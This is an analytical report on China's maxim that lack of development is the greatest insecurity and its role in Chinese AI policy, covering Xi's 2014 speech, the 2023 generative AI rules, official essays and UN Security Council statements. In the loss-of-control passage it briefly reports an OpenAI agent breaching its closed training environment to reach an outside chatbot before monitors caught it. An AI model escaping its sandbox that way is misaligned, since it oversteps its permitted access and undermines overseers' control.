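# China's doctrine that lack of development is the greatest insecurity, applied to AI

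## What the maxim says and where it came from

Chinese officials and scholars argue that a country without artificial intelligence (AI) cannot be safe, so developing AI is part of making it safe. They rely on the maxim "lack of development is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全) and its positive form, "development is the greatest security". The maxim matters for the most advanced AI systems because most proposals for preventing catastrophic harm from them involve restraint, such as tests before release, thresholds that a developer may not cross, or a pause in training. If holding back development is the greatest danger, those proposals are harder to justify. But the maxim grew out of older arguments about poverty and war, and China's leaders also say that there is no development without security.

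### Anquan, one word for safety and security

The Chinese word behind both "security" and "insecurity" is anquan (安全), which covers what English separates into safety from accidents and security from hostile threats. Chinese speakers use it for food hygiene, mine inspections and counter-espionage. "The greatest insecurity" can therefore mean poverty, dependence on foreign suppliers, attack or accident, and often several of these together.

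Officials use the word anquan very broadly. Lau (2025), surveying Chinese commentary on state security, noted that the Ministry of State Security had warned citizens about scanning apps, and that Hunan province listed food supply among its security tasks. Dependence also counts as a security concern. Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, describe a view in which China must catch up in advanced technology to protect its autonomy and national security. This breadth affects AI testing, because two laboratories could both publish good anquan scores after measuring rather different things. According to a comparison by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, foreign safety tests tend to look for malicious intentions and for dangers from the most advanced models, while Chinese tests look more for compliance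 with domestic laws, policies and values. The newsletter AI Safety in China relayed the comparison.

The maxim ranks dangers on a single scale, and the word anquan makes this possible by covering dangers with quite different causes and cures. More computing power may reduce a country's dependence on foreign chips, but it does not by itself make a model easier to stop. Someone who argues "without our own AI we are insecure" and concludes "so we should worry less about safety rules" has switched from anquan as security against dependence to anquan as safety from accidents. Chinese theorists can reply that official doctrine since 2014 has deliberately treated all these dangers as one field. That is a reason to consider them together, but it doesn't settle which is the largest.

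### Frontier AI and the limits on it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from these systems, either through misuse or through loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

The Chinese press uses shikong (失控), the word for "loss of control", more loosely. In a Science and Technology Daily article on whether AI needs to slow down, *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*, Hu Dingkun 胡 (2026) applied it to an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was training. On 20 September 2026 the agent found a hole in its closed training environment and connected to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised its highest alarm within 12 minutes, human reviewers stepped in 3 minutes later, and the company ended the training run after two and a half hours. This was not loss of control in the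 strict sense, because people could still stop the system and did.

A frontier limit is a rule that restricts how developers build or release frontier AI, such as a capability threshold, mandatory testing or a pause. A rule requiring labels on AI-generated pictures regulates AI but is not a frontier limit.

The maxim draws attention to capacity-building, which is help with computing power, data, skills, applications and regulation for countries that lack them. This help is meant to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that can develop and use advanced AI and those that cannot. Capacity-building is related to access, the ability to obtain chips, models, data and technical knowledge from abroad, but a supplier can withdraw access more easily than skills. Chinese diplomats address these offers mainly to the Global South, a diplomatic grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia,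 Latin America and the Middle East. One of the channels for this help is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and which was established in Shanghai in July 2026.

### From the "hard truth" to the "master key"

The priority on development is much older than the maxim. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms from 1978, told officials on a tour of the south in 1992 that "development is the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理). Security was already a concern, and in 1989 Deng had put the need for stability above everything else. Dependence on foreigners, however, looked mostly like an opportunity. In 1987 the state economist Wang Jian proposed that Chinese firms import raw materials, process them with China's surplus labour and export the products. The Center for Strategic Translation, an American group, describes this period in the glossary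 to its English edition of the Office of the Central National Security Commission's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2022).

The State Council warned in a 2006 plan that in vital fields "real core technologies cannot be bought", though it still expected Chinese firms to learn by joining the world economy. During the 2010s policy turned towards self-reliance, and American export controls then seemed to confirm the warning. As a result, the meaning of "development" broadened from chiefly growth, as Deng used it, to include the ability to make key technologies at home by the time the maxim was applied to AI.

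President Xi Jinping brought development and security into one framework in 2014. Sun Yeqing's *习近平安全观及其时代价值* records that on 15 April Xi introduced the comprehensive national security concept (总体国家安全观) at the first full meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body. The concept extends national security from the military and political fields to the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, the environment, resources and nuclear matters. The translators' glossary calls this a maximalist idea of security. Once economic and technological weakness count as security problems in their own right, it is easy to call lack of development an insecurity.

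Xi took a version of that step five weeks later, on 21 May, in a speech in Shanghai to the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia (CICA), a regional security forum. He said that development "means the greatest security and the master key to regional security issues", according to the official English text, *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation* (Xi, 2014). This is a fair translation of the People's Daily text, *积极树立亚洲安全观 共创安全合作新局面* (Xi 习, 2014), which has 发展就是最大安全 for the first half and 总钥匙 for "master key".

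Both versions limit the claim to "most Asian countries". In the surrounding passage, Xi said that peace cannot grow in poor soil, and he discussed livelihoods and the gap between rich and poor. He was making a claim about what causes conflict. He listed cyber security among Asia's challenges but did not discuss any technology that might be dangerous in itself.

The sentences just before the famous one matter as much, but their official English translation is less exact. The paragraph opens with 发展和安全并重, which means giving development and security equal weight, but is translated only as "focus on both". This phrase later recurs in Chinese AI policy. Xi then called development the foundation of security and security "the precondition for development", though the Chinese word, 条件, simply means "condition". Quoting only the "greatest security" line leaves out both the equal weighting and the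 point that development needs security too.

Foreign observers noticed a different gap, between Xi's speech and events in the region. Cohen (2014), in *‘Development is the Key to Peace’*, pointed out that tensions in the South China Sea were worsening, with riots against Chinese businesses in Vietnam, while the speech "seemed to take place in a different world".

Both China and the UN's development agency, UNDP, have argued that development and peace are linked. Xinhua's *Development holds key to unraveling global security crisis* reported that China's ambassador Zhang Jun made the case at the United Nations. UNDP's *The Security Dividend of Development* (2025) noted that over a billion people live in acute poverty, nearly half of them in places with conflict or fragile government. This is the kind of evidence the 2014 claim needs, although it is a correlation and war also makes people poor.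 It is little help in judging whether a highly capable AI system will stay under control.

From 2020 the pairing of development and security appeared in China's main planning documents. Jie Dalei of Peking University, in *理论视野下的安全与发展*, dates the change to 29 October 2020, when the Party's Central Committee made coordinating the two part of the guiding thought for the next five-year plan. Xi then announced two diplomatic programmes, the Global Development Initiative at the UN in September 2021 and the Global Security Initiative at the Boao Forum, a conference in southern China, in April 2022. China Daily's *GDI crucial for a stable world* (2026) counts the Global Development Initiative as the first of four such initiatives.

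"Development first" (发展优先) is a stated principle of the Global Development Initiative. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University 张 (2024), in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, explains that development had slipped to the edge of the international agenda and China wanted it back at the centre. In that context, the principle responds to the neglect of development and is not a ruling against safety, though it can sound like one. The concept paper for the Global Security Initiative names AI as a field where states should prevent and control security risks. Zhang reads the initiatives as a set, in which development is the material base of security and security is the basic premise of development, and treats the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 as a way of carrying them out.

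The government restated the pairing of development and security in May 2025 in a white paper on national security, the State Council Information Office 国务院新闻办公室's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025). Lau quotes its formula as "consolidating security in development while seeking development in security", which ranks neither above the other. A section heading in the white paper does put political security first (坚持把政治安全摆在首位), and political security in practice centres on the Party's hold on power. A year later, state security minister Chen Yixin kept to the two-sided formula in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), calling the coordination of development and security a major principle of Party rule. The Central Committee has also adopted this principle for the 2026–2030 plan.

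### Three readings

This history leaves the maxim open to at least three readings, which lead to different policies on frontier AI. Suppose, for example, that a government considers requiring outside experts to test every frontier model before release, and that this would delay each release by six months.

On the priority reading, development comes first when the two conflict. The economist Zhang Ming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences comes close to this view. In a speech reproduced in Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*, Zhang argued that China must not sacrifice development for security, because for a large developing country development is the greatest security. Zhang applies to China what Xi said of "most Asian countries". A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, as the research group CCAS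 summarised it, likewise made development the top priority, "at the same time" as ensuring political, economic, technological and other kinds of security. Someone who holds this reading will want to drop the testing rule unless it barely slows development. However, Zhang was talking about the economy, and applying his ranking to frontier risk requires a further argument.

On the more modest precondition reading, safety requires development. A state with no engineers, computing power or working AI industry cannot test models, notice an attack or enforce its own rules. Xi's barren soil metaphor and Zhang Dongdong's "material base" both fit this reading. It is probably the most defensible version, but it proves less than it seems to, because development could be necessary for safety without being sufficient, and the reading does not specify how much development is enough. It applies most strongly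 to countries with almost no AI capacity. A country that already builds some of the world's best models has largely met the condition and could adopt the testing rule without contradicting this reading.

Recent official language on AI mostly follows the mutual-dependence reading, in which development and security need each other. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi compared AI to a thousand-li horse, the legendary horse of Chinese proverb, which should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), explained that development needs speed and that steadiness is its foundation. This reverses the 2014 formulation, in which development was the foundation of security. A month before the speech, a People's Daily headline had likewise called for high-level security to escort high-quality AI development (*以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*,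 2026).

The formula of mutual dependence rules out giving up either goal, but it doesn't resolve the case of the six-month delay. Arcesati and Creemers describe the two imperatives as "at once reinforcing and competing", and the formula covers only the reinforcing part. When the two compete, someone has to decide which gives way. Zhang Dongdong's article has the same difficulty. Zhang calls development the root of global AI governance but also wants developers to consider safety first at every stage from design to operation.

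### Who has used the negative wording

The positive and negative forms of the maxim mean different things. Development could be the greatest source of security without its absence being the greatest danger, just as a good diet may do more for a person's health than anything else even though a fall from a roof is worse than a bad diet. Xi's 2014 sentence, the positive form, ranks sources of security. Only the negative form ranks dangers, so only that form, if true of AI, implies that loss of control is a lesser danger than not developing.

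Neither Xi's speech nor Zhang Ming's statement contains the negative form. It does appear, nearly word for word and about AI, in the headline of Caixin's interview with the scientist and educator Gong Ke, 财新网's *对话龚克* (28 October 2026): 不发展才是最大的不安全. The added particle 才, which is also in Deng's "hard truth", gives the sense that the greatest insecurity is failing to develop rather than what people usually fear. But the first half of the headline says that AI development must go together with safety. Gong's position, as Caixin summarizes it, is milder than the slogan. He argues that nobody should demand absolute safety and stop for want of it, and he favors agile governance and building ethical rules into engineering design.

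No known Chinese law, state plan or white paper says that failing to develop AI is the greatest insecurity. A signed essay, such as the one by science minister Yin Hejun, carries less authority than those documents. The nearest wording from an official meeting dates from 17 September 2026, when ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) discussed AI in Nanning. Chen Gang, Party secretary of the Guangxi region, told them that risk was no reason to give up developing AI and that governments must learn to use both accelerator and brake. Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (2026) that the meeting adopted the first of these statements as one of its five points of consensus. This consensus point is much weaker than Gong's headline, because a government can agree not to give up AI and still accept the testing rule, a capability threshold or a temporary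 pause.

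## How the maxim entered Chinese AI policy

China's national AI policy began as a plan to build an industry, with most of the rules to follow later. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The plan mainly encouraged development, but it also set a timetable for writing AI regulations through 2030 (Sheehan 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*).

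The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the plan, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, played only a marginal role. Provinces and cities competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. Chinese start-ups received 11 percent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2016 and 48 percent in 2017, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). The argument for rapid development was national competitiveness, and nobody yet needed a maxim about security to support it.

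In March 2019 Wang Zhigang, then science minister, told reporters that AI was developing faster than law and morality in China and elsewhere, and that its development might be too aggressive (Xia 2019, *Tech minister*). The CAC then took the lead in regulating AI. It issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, and set up a registry where developers file details of their algorithms. It finished the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

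### The 2023 rules, draft and final

ChatGPT came out soon after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a year in which China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent. Despite these pressures, the CAC's first draft rules for generative AI were strict. The agency published them on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version appeared in July and took effect on 15 August. The comparison below uses the English texts in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

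| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Names research and development in its scope (Art. 2) | Exempts research, development and use that do not serve the mainland public (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities (Art. 7) |
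| Security assessment | All services, before they open to the public (Art. 6) | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilize people (Art. 17) |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect all users (Art. 10) | Protect minors (Art. 10) |
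| User data | No profiling from what users type (Art. 11) | No collection of unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None; warnings, correction orders and suspension remain (Art. 21) |

After the changes on accuracy and training data, companies had to make an effort to meet the requirements but no longer had to guarantee the result. A language model composes text from statistical patterns and will sometimes state falsehoods, so a company that had to guarantee true output could hardly have offered a chatbot. Sheehan, writing just before the final text came out, thought the requirement might be insurmountable.

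Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. For instance, the final text no longer requires users to give their real identity, but the deep synthesis rules already required this.

The research exemption is the most important change for frontier AI. The Chinese wording of the draft is looser than its English translation, and a lawyer could have argued that the draft covered only developers who also served the public. The final text resolved this ambiguity in the developers' favour, so a company may train a very capable model and use it internally without these rules applying. The rules therefore begin too late to address the risk that people lose control of a model during training or internal testing.

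The redraft also added support for development, which the earlier draft had covered in one short article. A new principle in Article 3 gives development and security equal emphasis, the formula Xi used in Shanghai in 2014, and calls for "tolerant and cautious" regulation graded by type of service. Article 5 encourages AI applications in every industry. Article 6 promises shared computing resources, public platforms for training data and the orderly opening of government data, and encourages home-grown algorithms and chips. Article 16 directs ministries to find regulatory methods compatible with innovation.

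The political controls changed little. Both versions require adherence to "core socialist values" and prohibit incitement to subversion or separatism. The final text also banned content that harms the nation's image and added a power to block foreign services that break the rules. The 2023 revisions therefore gave more weight to development relative to truthfulness, user protection and oversight of research, but not relative to political security, which the 2025 white paper would put first.

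Scholars, technology companies and lawyers pressed for the changes. Singer and Sheehan describe scholars holding roundtables and publishing specific amendments, while large technology companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu had a particular interest because it had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft. The law firm Han Kun (2023) published a commentary on the difficulties the draft could cause in practice and suggested ways to deal with them.

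The CAC had drafted the rules alone, but seven agencies issued them. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, was listed second. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of bureaucratic influence.

The maxim's clearest link to the rules comes from the scholarly debate. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", in Singer and Sheehan's translation. They describe this negative form of the maxim as a phrase often heard in Party circles. The title is good evidence that the maxim was part of the argument for softer rules, but the ministries left the maxim out of the text and used the milder formula of equal emphasis instead.

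Even the softened rules require a demanding test before release. Developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them, a process that AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* compares to licensing. A developer tests the model on a bank of questions about listed risks, and regulators get access before launch to check its performance. Regulators registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. This system shows that the government does not read the maxim as forbidding every delay for safety. But the tests mostly cover prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so the system resembles a limit on frontier AI more in its procedure than in what it tests for.

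### Yin Hejun's essay

Yin Hejun, who succeeded Wang Zhigang as science minister, also used the maxim in an essay about AI for China Cyberspace (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. The essay, written some time after the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, mentions the summit favourably. The newsletter AI Safety in China covered the essay in its fourteenth issue. The newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, supplied the English wording in general use.

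Yin called for better AI governance based on the idea that "development is the greatest security", and for "equal emphasis on development and governance". The second phrase departs slightly from the usual formula, which pairs development with security. If Concordia AI's translation is exact, Yin grouped security with development and balanced governance against them, which can make governance look like a drawback. Yin warned against "improper governance" that suppresses innovation, but the essay also supported ethical rules, orderly progress on AI legislation and more international cooperation, so it did not oppose regulation as such.

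In the essay, Yin argued for moving quickly because of rivalry between states, calling AI the largest variable in the restructuring of national competitiveness and a new focus of competition among the great powers. Concordia AI found little in the essay about the safety of frontier systems. Yin probably understood insecurity as a country falling behind rather than people losing control of AI.

Yin's other writing supports this interpretation. In People's Daily in November 2024, Yin quoted Xi as saying that security is the premise of development and development the guarantee of security, then turned directly to foreign technology restrictions and the need for self-reliance. By June 2026 Yin's tone was more urgent, warning in the Party journal Qiushi that "advancing slowly is also to retreat" (Yin 2026, *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance*). That goes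 further than the maxim, because it treats even slow development as a loss. Applied to frontier AI, it would count against any testing rule that delayed a release by six months. But Yin was writing about a group of industries, including quantum technology, fusion and biotechnology, and did not discuss tests for dangerous models.

Foreign minister Wang Yi also used the formula of equal emphasis but gave the brakes more prominence, saying in March 2024 that they should be checked before setting off, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory, was closer to Yin. He argued in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* that whoever leads in AI gains a stronger voice in the world and a firm basis for long-term stability at home.

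### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones, which somewhat weakened the case for catching up. That April Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and unprecedented risks and challenges. Singer and Sheehan quote the half about risks as a sign of rising concern over frontier safety. The full sentence, which the commentator Zhang Xin quoted in an opinion article for the news site Huanqiu, puts the opportunities first. Zhang's list of risks starts with biased algorithms and ends with technology getting out of control, and he also counts foreign technology blockades as a source of insecurity.

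"AI Plus", the government's main domestic programme for using AI, aims to spread it through the rest of the economy. Premier Li Qiang announced the programme in the Government Work Report of 5 March 2024, according to Wei (2024), who heads the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan still described it as more a rallying cry than a policy, but local governments had responded with targets. Liaoning province, for example, planned an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

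A month later the State Council issued formal guidance on AI Plus. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025), the guidance contains six key actions and eight foundational supports meant to bring AI into research, industry and people's daily welfare. The article describes this as safe and orderly development.

In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published a report that clarifies how safety fits into the programme. It describes AI Plus as a flywheel in which innovation leads to new uses and new uses prompt more innovation. The institute's researchers wrote that the industry can develop sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the flywheel. This reasoning gives a ministry a good reason to fix faults that would put customers off, such as leaked data or unreliable medical advice. It gives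 less reason to spend money on dangers that haven't yet interrupted anyone's business, which include most loss-of-control risks.

The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 strikes the same balance. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power while improving ethical rules and safety oversight. AI Safety in China judged it to be mainly a policy signal that created no new binding obligations.

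The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continued along both lines. Yin presented its AI priorities at a press conference on 24 October 2025, and two news reports fairly emphasized different parts of the presentation. Li's *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies* (2025) stressed planning from the top and faster development. MLex's *China outlines plan to tighten AI governance, boost core technologies breakthroughs* (2025) began with regulation, since Yin had also promised better laws and standards.

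The CAC, which had written the strict 2023 draft, also adopted the language of development. Its chief engineer, Wu Dong, said in November 2025 that China would continue to prioritize AI development under the new plan (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry, was more worried about rules lagging behind the technology. He denied that strict regulation and fast development were opposing options in an interview that China Daily excerpted in March 2026.

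### Do control and growth take turns?

Singer and Sheehan, who work at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offer the best-known explanation for these shifts. In their account, Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically vulnerable and need growth, and tighten it when they feel strong. They divide the record into four periods:

- **2017 to early 2020:** heavy investment and few rules, while China was trying to catch up.
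- **2020 to late 2022:** a crackdown on technology companies, while leaders felt confident and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021.
- **Late 2022 to early 2025:** looser rules, after ChatGPT and an economic slump.
- **From early 2025:** a crossroads, with strong AI companies in a weak economy.

In the earlier periods, technological confidence and economic strength had risen and fallen together. In 2025 they diverged, as DeepSeek's success restored confidence while venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening, such as new labelling rules and reports that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports, but did not predict a full return to control. They expected a stronger economy to make such a return easier.

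The account explains the 2023 redraft well. On this view, the maxim was persuasive that year because leaders thought China was behind, and it should become less persuasive as China catches up. That fits the precondition reading of the maxim.

The timing of the rules is harder to reconcile with the theory. Sheehan's own earlier paper traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to a Party backlash against ByteDance's media apps in 2017, at the start of the supposedly permissive period. Officials became concerned about deepfakes between 2017 and 2019. Part of the apparent swing towards control after 2020 may therefore be the ordinary delay between noticing a problem and regulating it. Three completed periods are also a small sample for testing a theory with two causes, especially when both causes moved together in all three.

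The events of 2026 partly support the account. Official attention to risk increased. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Xi made his first known reference to loss of control over AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, though its analysts doubted that this showed concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that a third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework had appeared. In October it covered new export controls on AI and experts' drafts of an AI law. This is what one would expect from a government that feels technologically strong.

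But the push for development did not weaken. Yin's warning against advancing slowly came out a month before Xi's speech, and AI Plus continued. Development and control both gained emphasis in 2026, which would be surprising if the government alternated between them. Singer and Sheehan group censorship and rules on loss of control together as "control", but it may help to separate them. Censorship protects the Party from what users read, while rules on loss of control protect everyone from what a system might do. A confident government could want more of one without wanting more of the other.

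The latest step came from the NDRC, the economic planning agency. On 3 November 2026 it said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as Phoenix reported that month under the headline "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'". The NDRC's rise in 2023 had accompanied a loosening of the rules, so its support for new ones suggests that planners no longer see legislation mainly as a brake on growth. But this is only an announcement, and China has put off a general AI law before. Standards for the whole life cycle would have to cover training and internal use, which the 2023 rules exempted. If legislators keep that exemption, the most dangerous part of frontier development will remain outside the main binding rules, whatever wording on development and security appears in the law's first articles.

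## How development is supposed to produce safety

The laws and plans that pair development with security rarely explain how building more AI would make anyone safer. Chinese diplomats have come closer to an explanation at the UN Security Council, which held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and has returned to the subject every year since. Their speeches contain four separate claims:

- **Weak links:** countries without technology become openings for attackers.
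- **Governing capacity:** only a country that understands and can build AI can regulate it.
- **Exclusion:** an unequal distribution of AI breeds dependence and conflict.
- **Denial of access:** barriers to technology do more harm than the technology does.

A listener could accept any one of these and reject the others, because they concern different dangers and need different evidence.

The diplomats also ask for control over AI directly, without deriving it from development. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that safety was "the bottom line that must be upheld". He wanted humankind to be able to press the "pause button" at critical moments, and leading companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. That comes close to a limit on frontier AI, though Zhang named no threshold or enforcer. An unofficial English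 copy of the speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), has "stop button" instead, which is a stronger demand. Zhang also warned against AI running off like a wild horse, three years before Xi used the image of a thousand-li horse. He ended by promising that China would "continue to prioritize development".

### Countries without technology as weak links

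Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, made the weak-links claim to the Council in October 2024, at a briefing on how scientific developments affect peace. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2024), he said bridging the digital divide was necessary for dealing with security risks as well as for common development. Developing countries, he said, had long been excluded from technological progress and "can easily become weak links in global security".

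Fu did not explain the mechanism, but earlier in the speech he had listed online terrorist recruitment, deepfakes, cyberattacks and cyber espionage. The argument is presumably that attackers look for poorly defended targets, and that countries with few engineers and old equipment are easier to attack. Because networks and payment systems cross borders, an attacker who gets into one country can use it as a route into others. Helping the weakest countries catch up would therefore protect everybody, including the countries that pay for the help.

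There is good evidence that the gap exists. In September 2025, Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, gave figures for Africa, according to the automatic transcript of the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Internet coverage was 38 percent, against a world average above 68 percent. Only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations on information technology. Africa had 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. These figures show weak infrastructure and thin regulation, but not how often attackers exploit them.

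The argument depends mostly on the assumption that catching up in general also improves a country's defences. Fu offered the Global South support with AI infrastructure, industry, talent, data and security governance, but only the last is directly about protection. A new data centre does little for a country's defences and gives attackers another target. A clinic that replaces its paper records with digital ones can lose them to ransomware. Development may therefore increase exposure before it increases protection. Whether it does depends on practical matters such as who installs security updates and who responds to a breach.

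The claim also assumes that technical skill protects the rest of the world wherever it appears. At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), held in December, South Korea's representative, Hwang, warned that AI could make cyberattacks by states like North Korea more sophisticated. North Korea steals cryptocurrency to finance its weapons of mass destruction. It is poor, but its neighbours worry about its skills and intentions rather than its lack of technology. Few countries that receive capacity-building have a comparable weapons programme, so the case limits the claim without refuting it.

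If people lose control of an AI system, it will probably happen where developers train the most capable models, as when an OpenAI agent got out of its training environment in September 2026. Better defences in other countries could limit what such a system did next, but they would not change the chance of losing control in the first place.

### Learning to govern AI by building it

The governing-capacity claim is the most technical of the four and the most promising for addressing frontier risk. Its premises are that regulators cannot test AI systems they do not understand, that understanding comes from building them, and that AI tools can detect attacks and faults that people would miss.

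Fu gave the best official version of this argument in December 2024. According to the UN Security Council's record, he called for equal attention to security and development, "reasonable and feasible technologies for AI governance", and systems for risk assessment and testing. He also wanted better training for people who work on AI. He said scientific problems could not be solved by standing idle or letting fear "paralyse our progress".

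In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025), Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan of Southwest University of Finance and Economics write that without breakthroughs in AI technology, it is hard to solve the safety problems that arise as AI develops. The diplomats leave out this step in the reasoning. Liu and Xu also call promoting security through development a core meaning of Xi's comprehensive national security concept. Their article carries no official authority.

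Part of the reasoning is sound. Liu and Xu distinguish risks that come from the technology itself, such as opaque algorithms and false output, from risks that come from its use, such as fraud and unemployment. Regulators can address fraud with ordinary law, but making a model more reliable takes technical work. As an example of AI used to manage digital risk, Liu and Xu cite a security centre that the Chinese company Sangfor has set up in several Southeast Asian countries. It uses a language model to help find attacks, and they report much faster detection and response but give no figures.

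The premise also has support outside China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that governments must "develop State capacity", as the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* reports. Clark noted that there were no agreed standards for testing AI systems for misuse or safety. But he wanted governments to be able to check on companies, and a government can do that without a frontier developer of its own. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council in 2025 that his country's AI Security Institute had more dedicated researchers than anywhere else. To test models that other organisations build, the institute needs engineers, computing power and permission to examine the models, which is much less than a national AI industry requires.

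The argument depends on whether learning to make AI more powerful also teaches people how to keep it under control. The passage that follows Liu and Xu's key sentence gives little reason to think it does. As the foundation for safety, they list advanced chips, software for programming them, language processing, and a national computing capacity of 302 exaflops in 2022, the second largest in the world. They go on to DeepSeek, industrial uses and the training of talent. None of these is a way of finding out whether a model will accept correction. Elsewhere in the article they discuss safety work, including the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which addresses loss of control, and a "45-degree law" from the Shanghai AI Laboratory for balancing safety with performance. So they know that safety needs work of its own, but their argument from development doesn't provide it.

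The strongest evidence against the idea that building AI teaches people to control it comes from the countries that are already ahead. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would not harm people and would always follow instructions. If building AI taught control, the leading laboratories should have learned it first. Bengio asked for separate investment in safety research and in technology for verifying international agreements.

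A defender of the claim can reply that researchers cannot study failures in systems they have never had. Some faults may appear only in very capable models, and a country without such models must rely on other people's reports of those faults. This is a good argument for giving more researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for training more models, since a laboratory can examine an existing model without building a better one.

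### Exclusion, dependence and conflict

Fu told the Council in December 2024 that AI was "not a cake to be divided among a small group" and cited Xi's appeal at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro not to let AI become a game for the rich and powerful. In September 2026, he called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that the digital and AI divide must not deepen the development divide, according to Xinhua's Chinese report *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*.

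This claim has the widest support outside China of the four. Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN Security Council in December 2024 that a world of AI haves and have-nots would be one of "perpetual instability". At the same meeting, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, called fair access to AI tools, training and infrastructure a matter of global stability as well as fairness. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned in 2025 of a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain.

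The first link between development and security in these speeches is dependence. Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, the president of Somalia, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that control over technology and data too often lies outside the communities it affects, and spoke of digital colonialism. A government that runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign models can lose access to them if the supplier raises its prices or another government orders the supplier to stop. The second link is grievance. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said at the same meeting that a wider gap between rich and poor countries would worsen causes of conflict rooted in delayed development. Liu and Xu likewise write that the growing digital divide produces unbalanced development and "security anxiety" (安全焦虑).

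Dependence creates insecurity because a supplier who can withdraw a service has power over the customer. A ministry that replaces an American cloud service with a Chinese one still depends on a foreign supplier. Training helps more, and vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu promised in September 2025 that China would provide developing countries with 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy. How much these programmes reduce countries' reliance on foreign suppliers will depend on what the participants can run by themselves afterwards.

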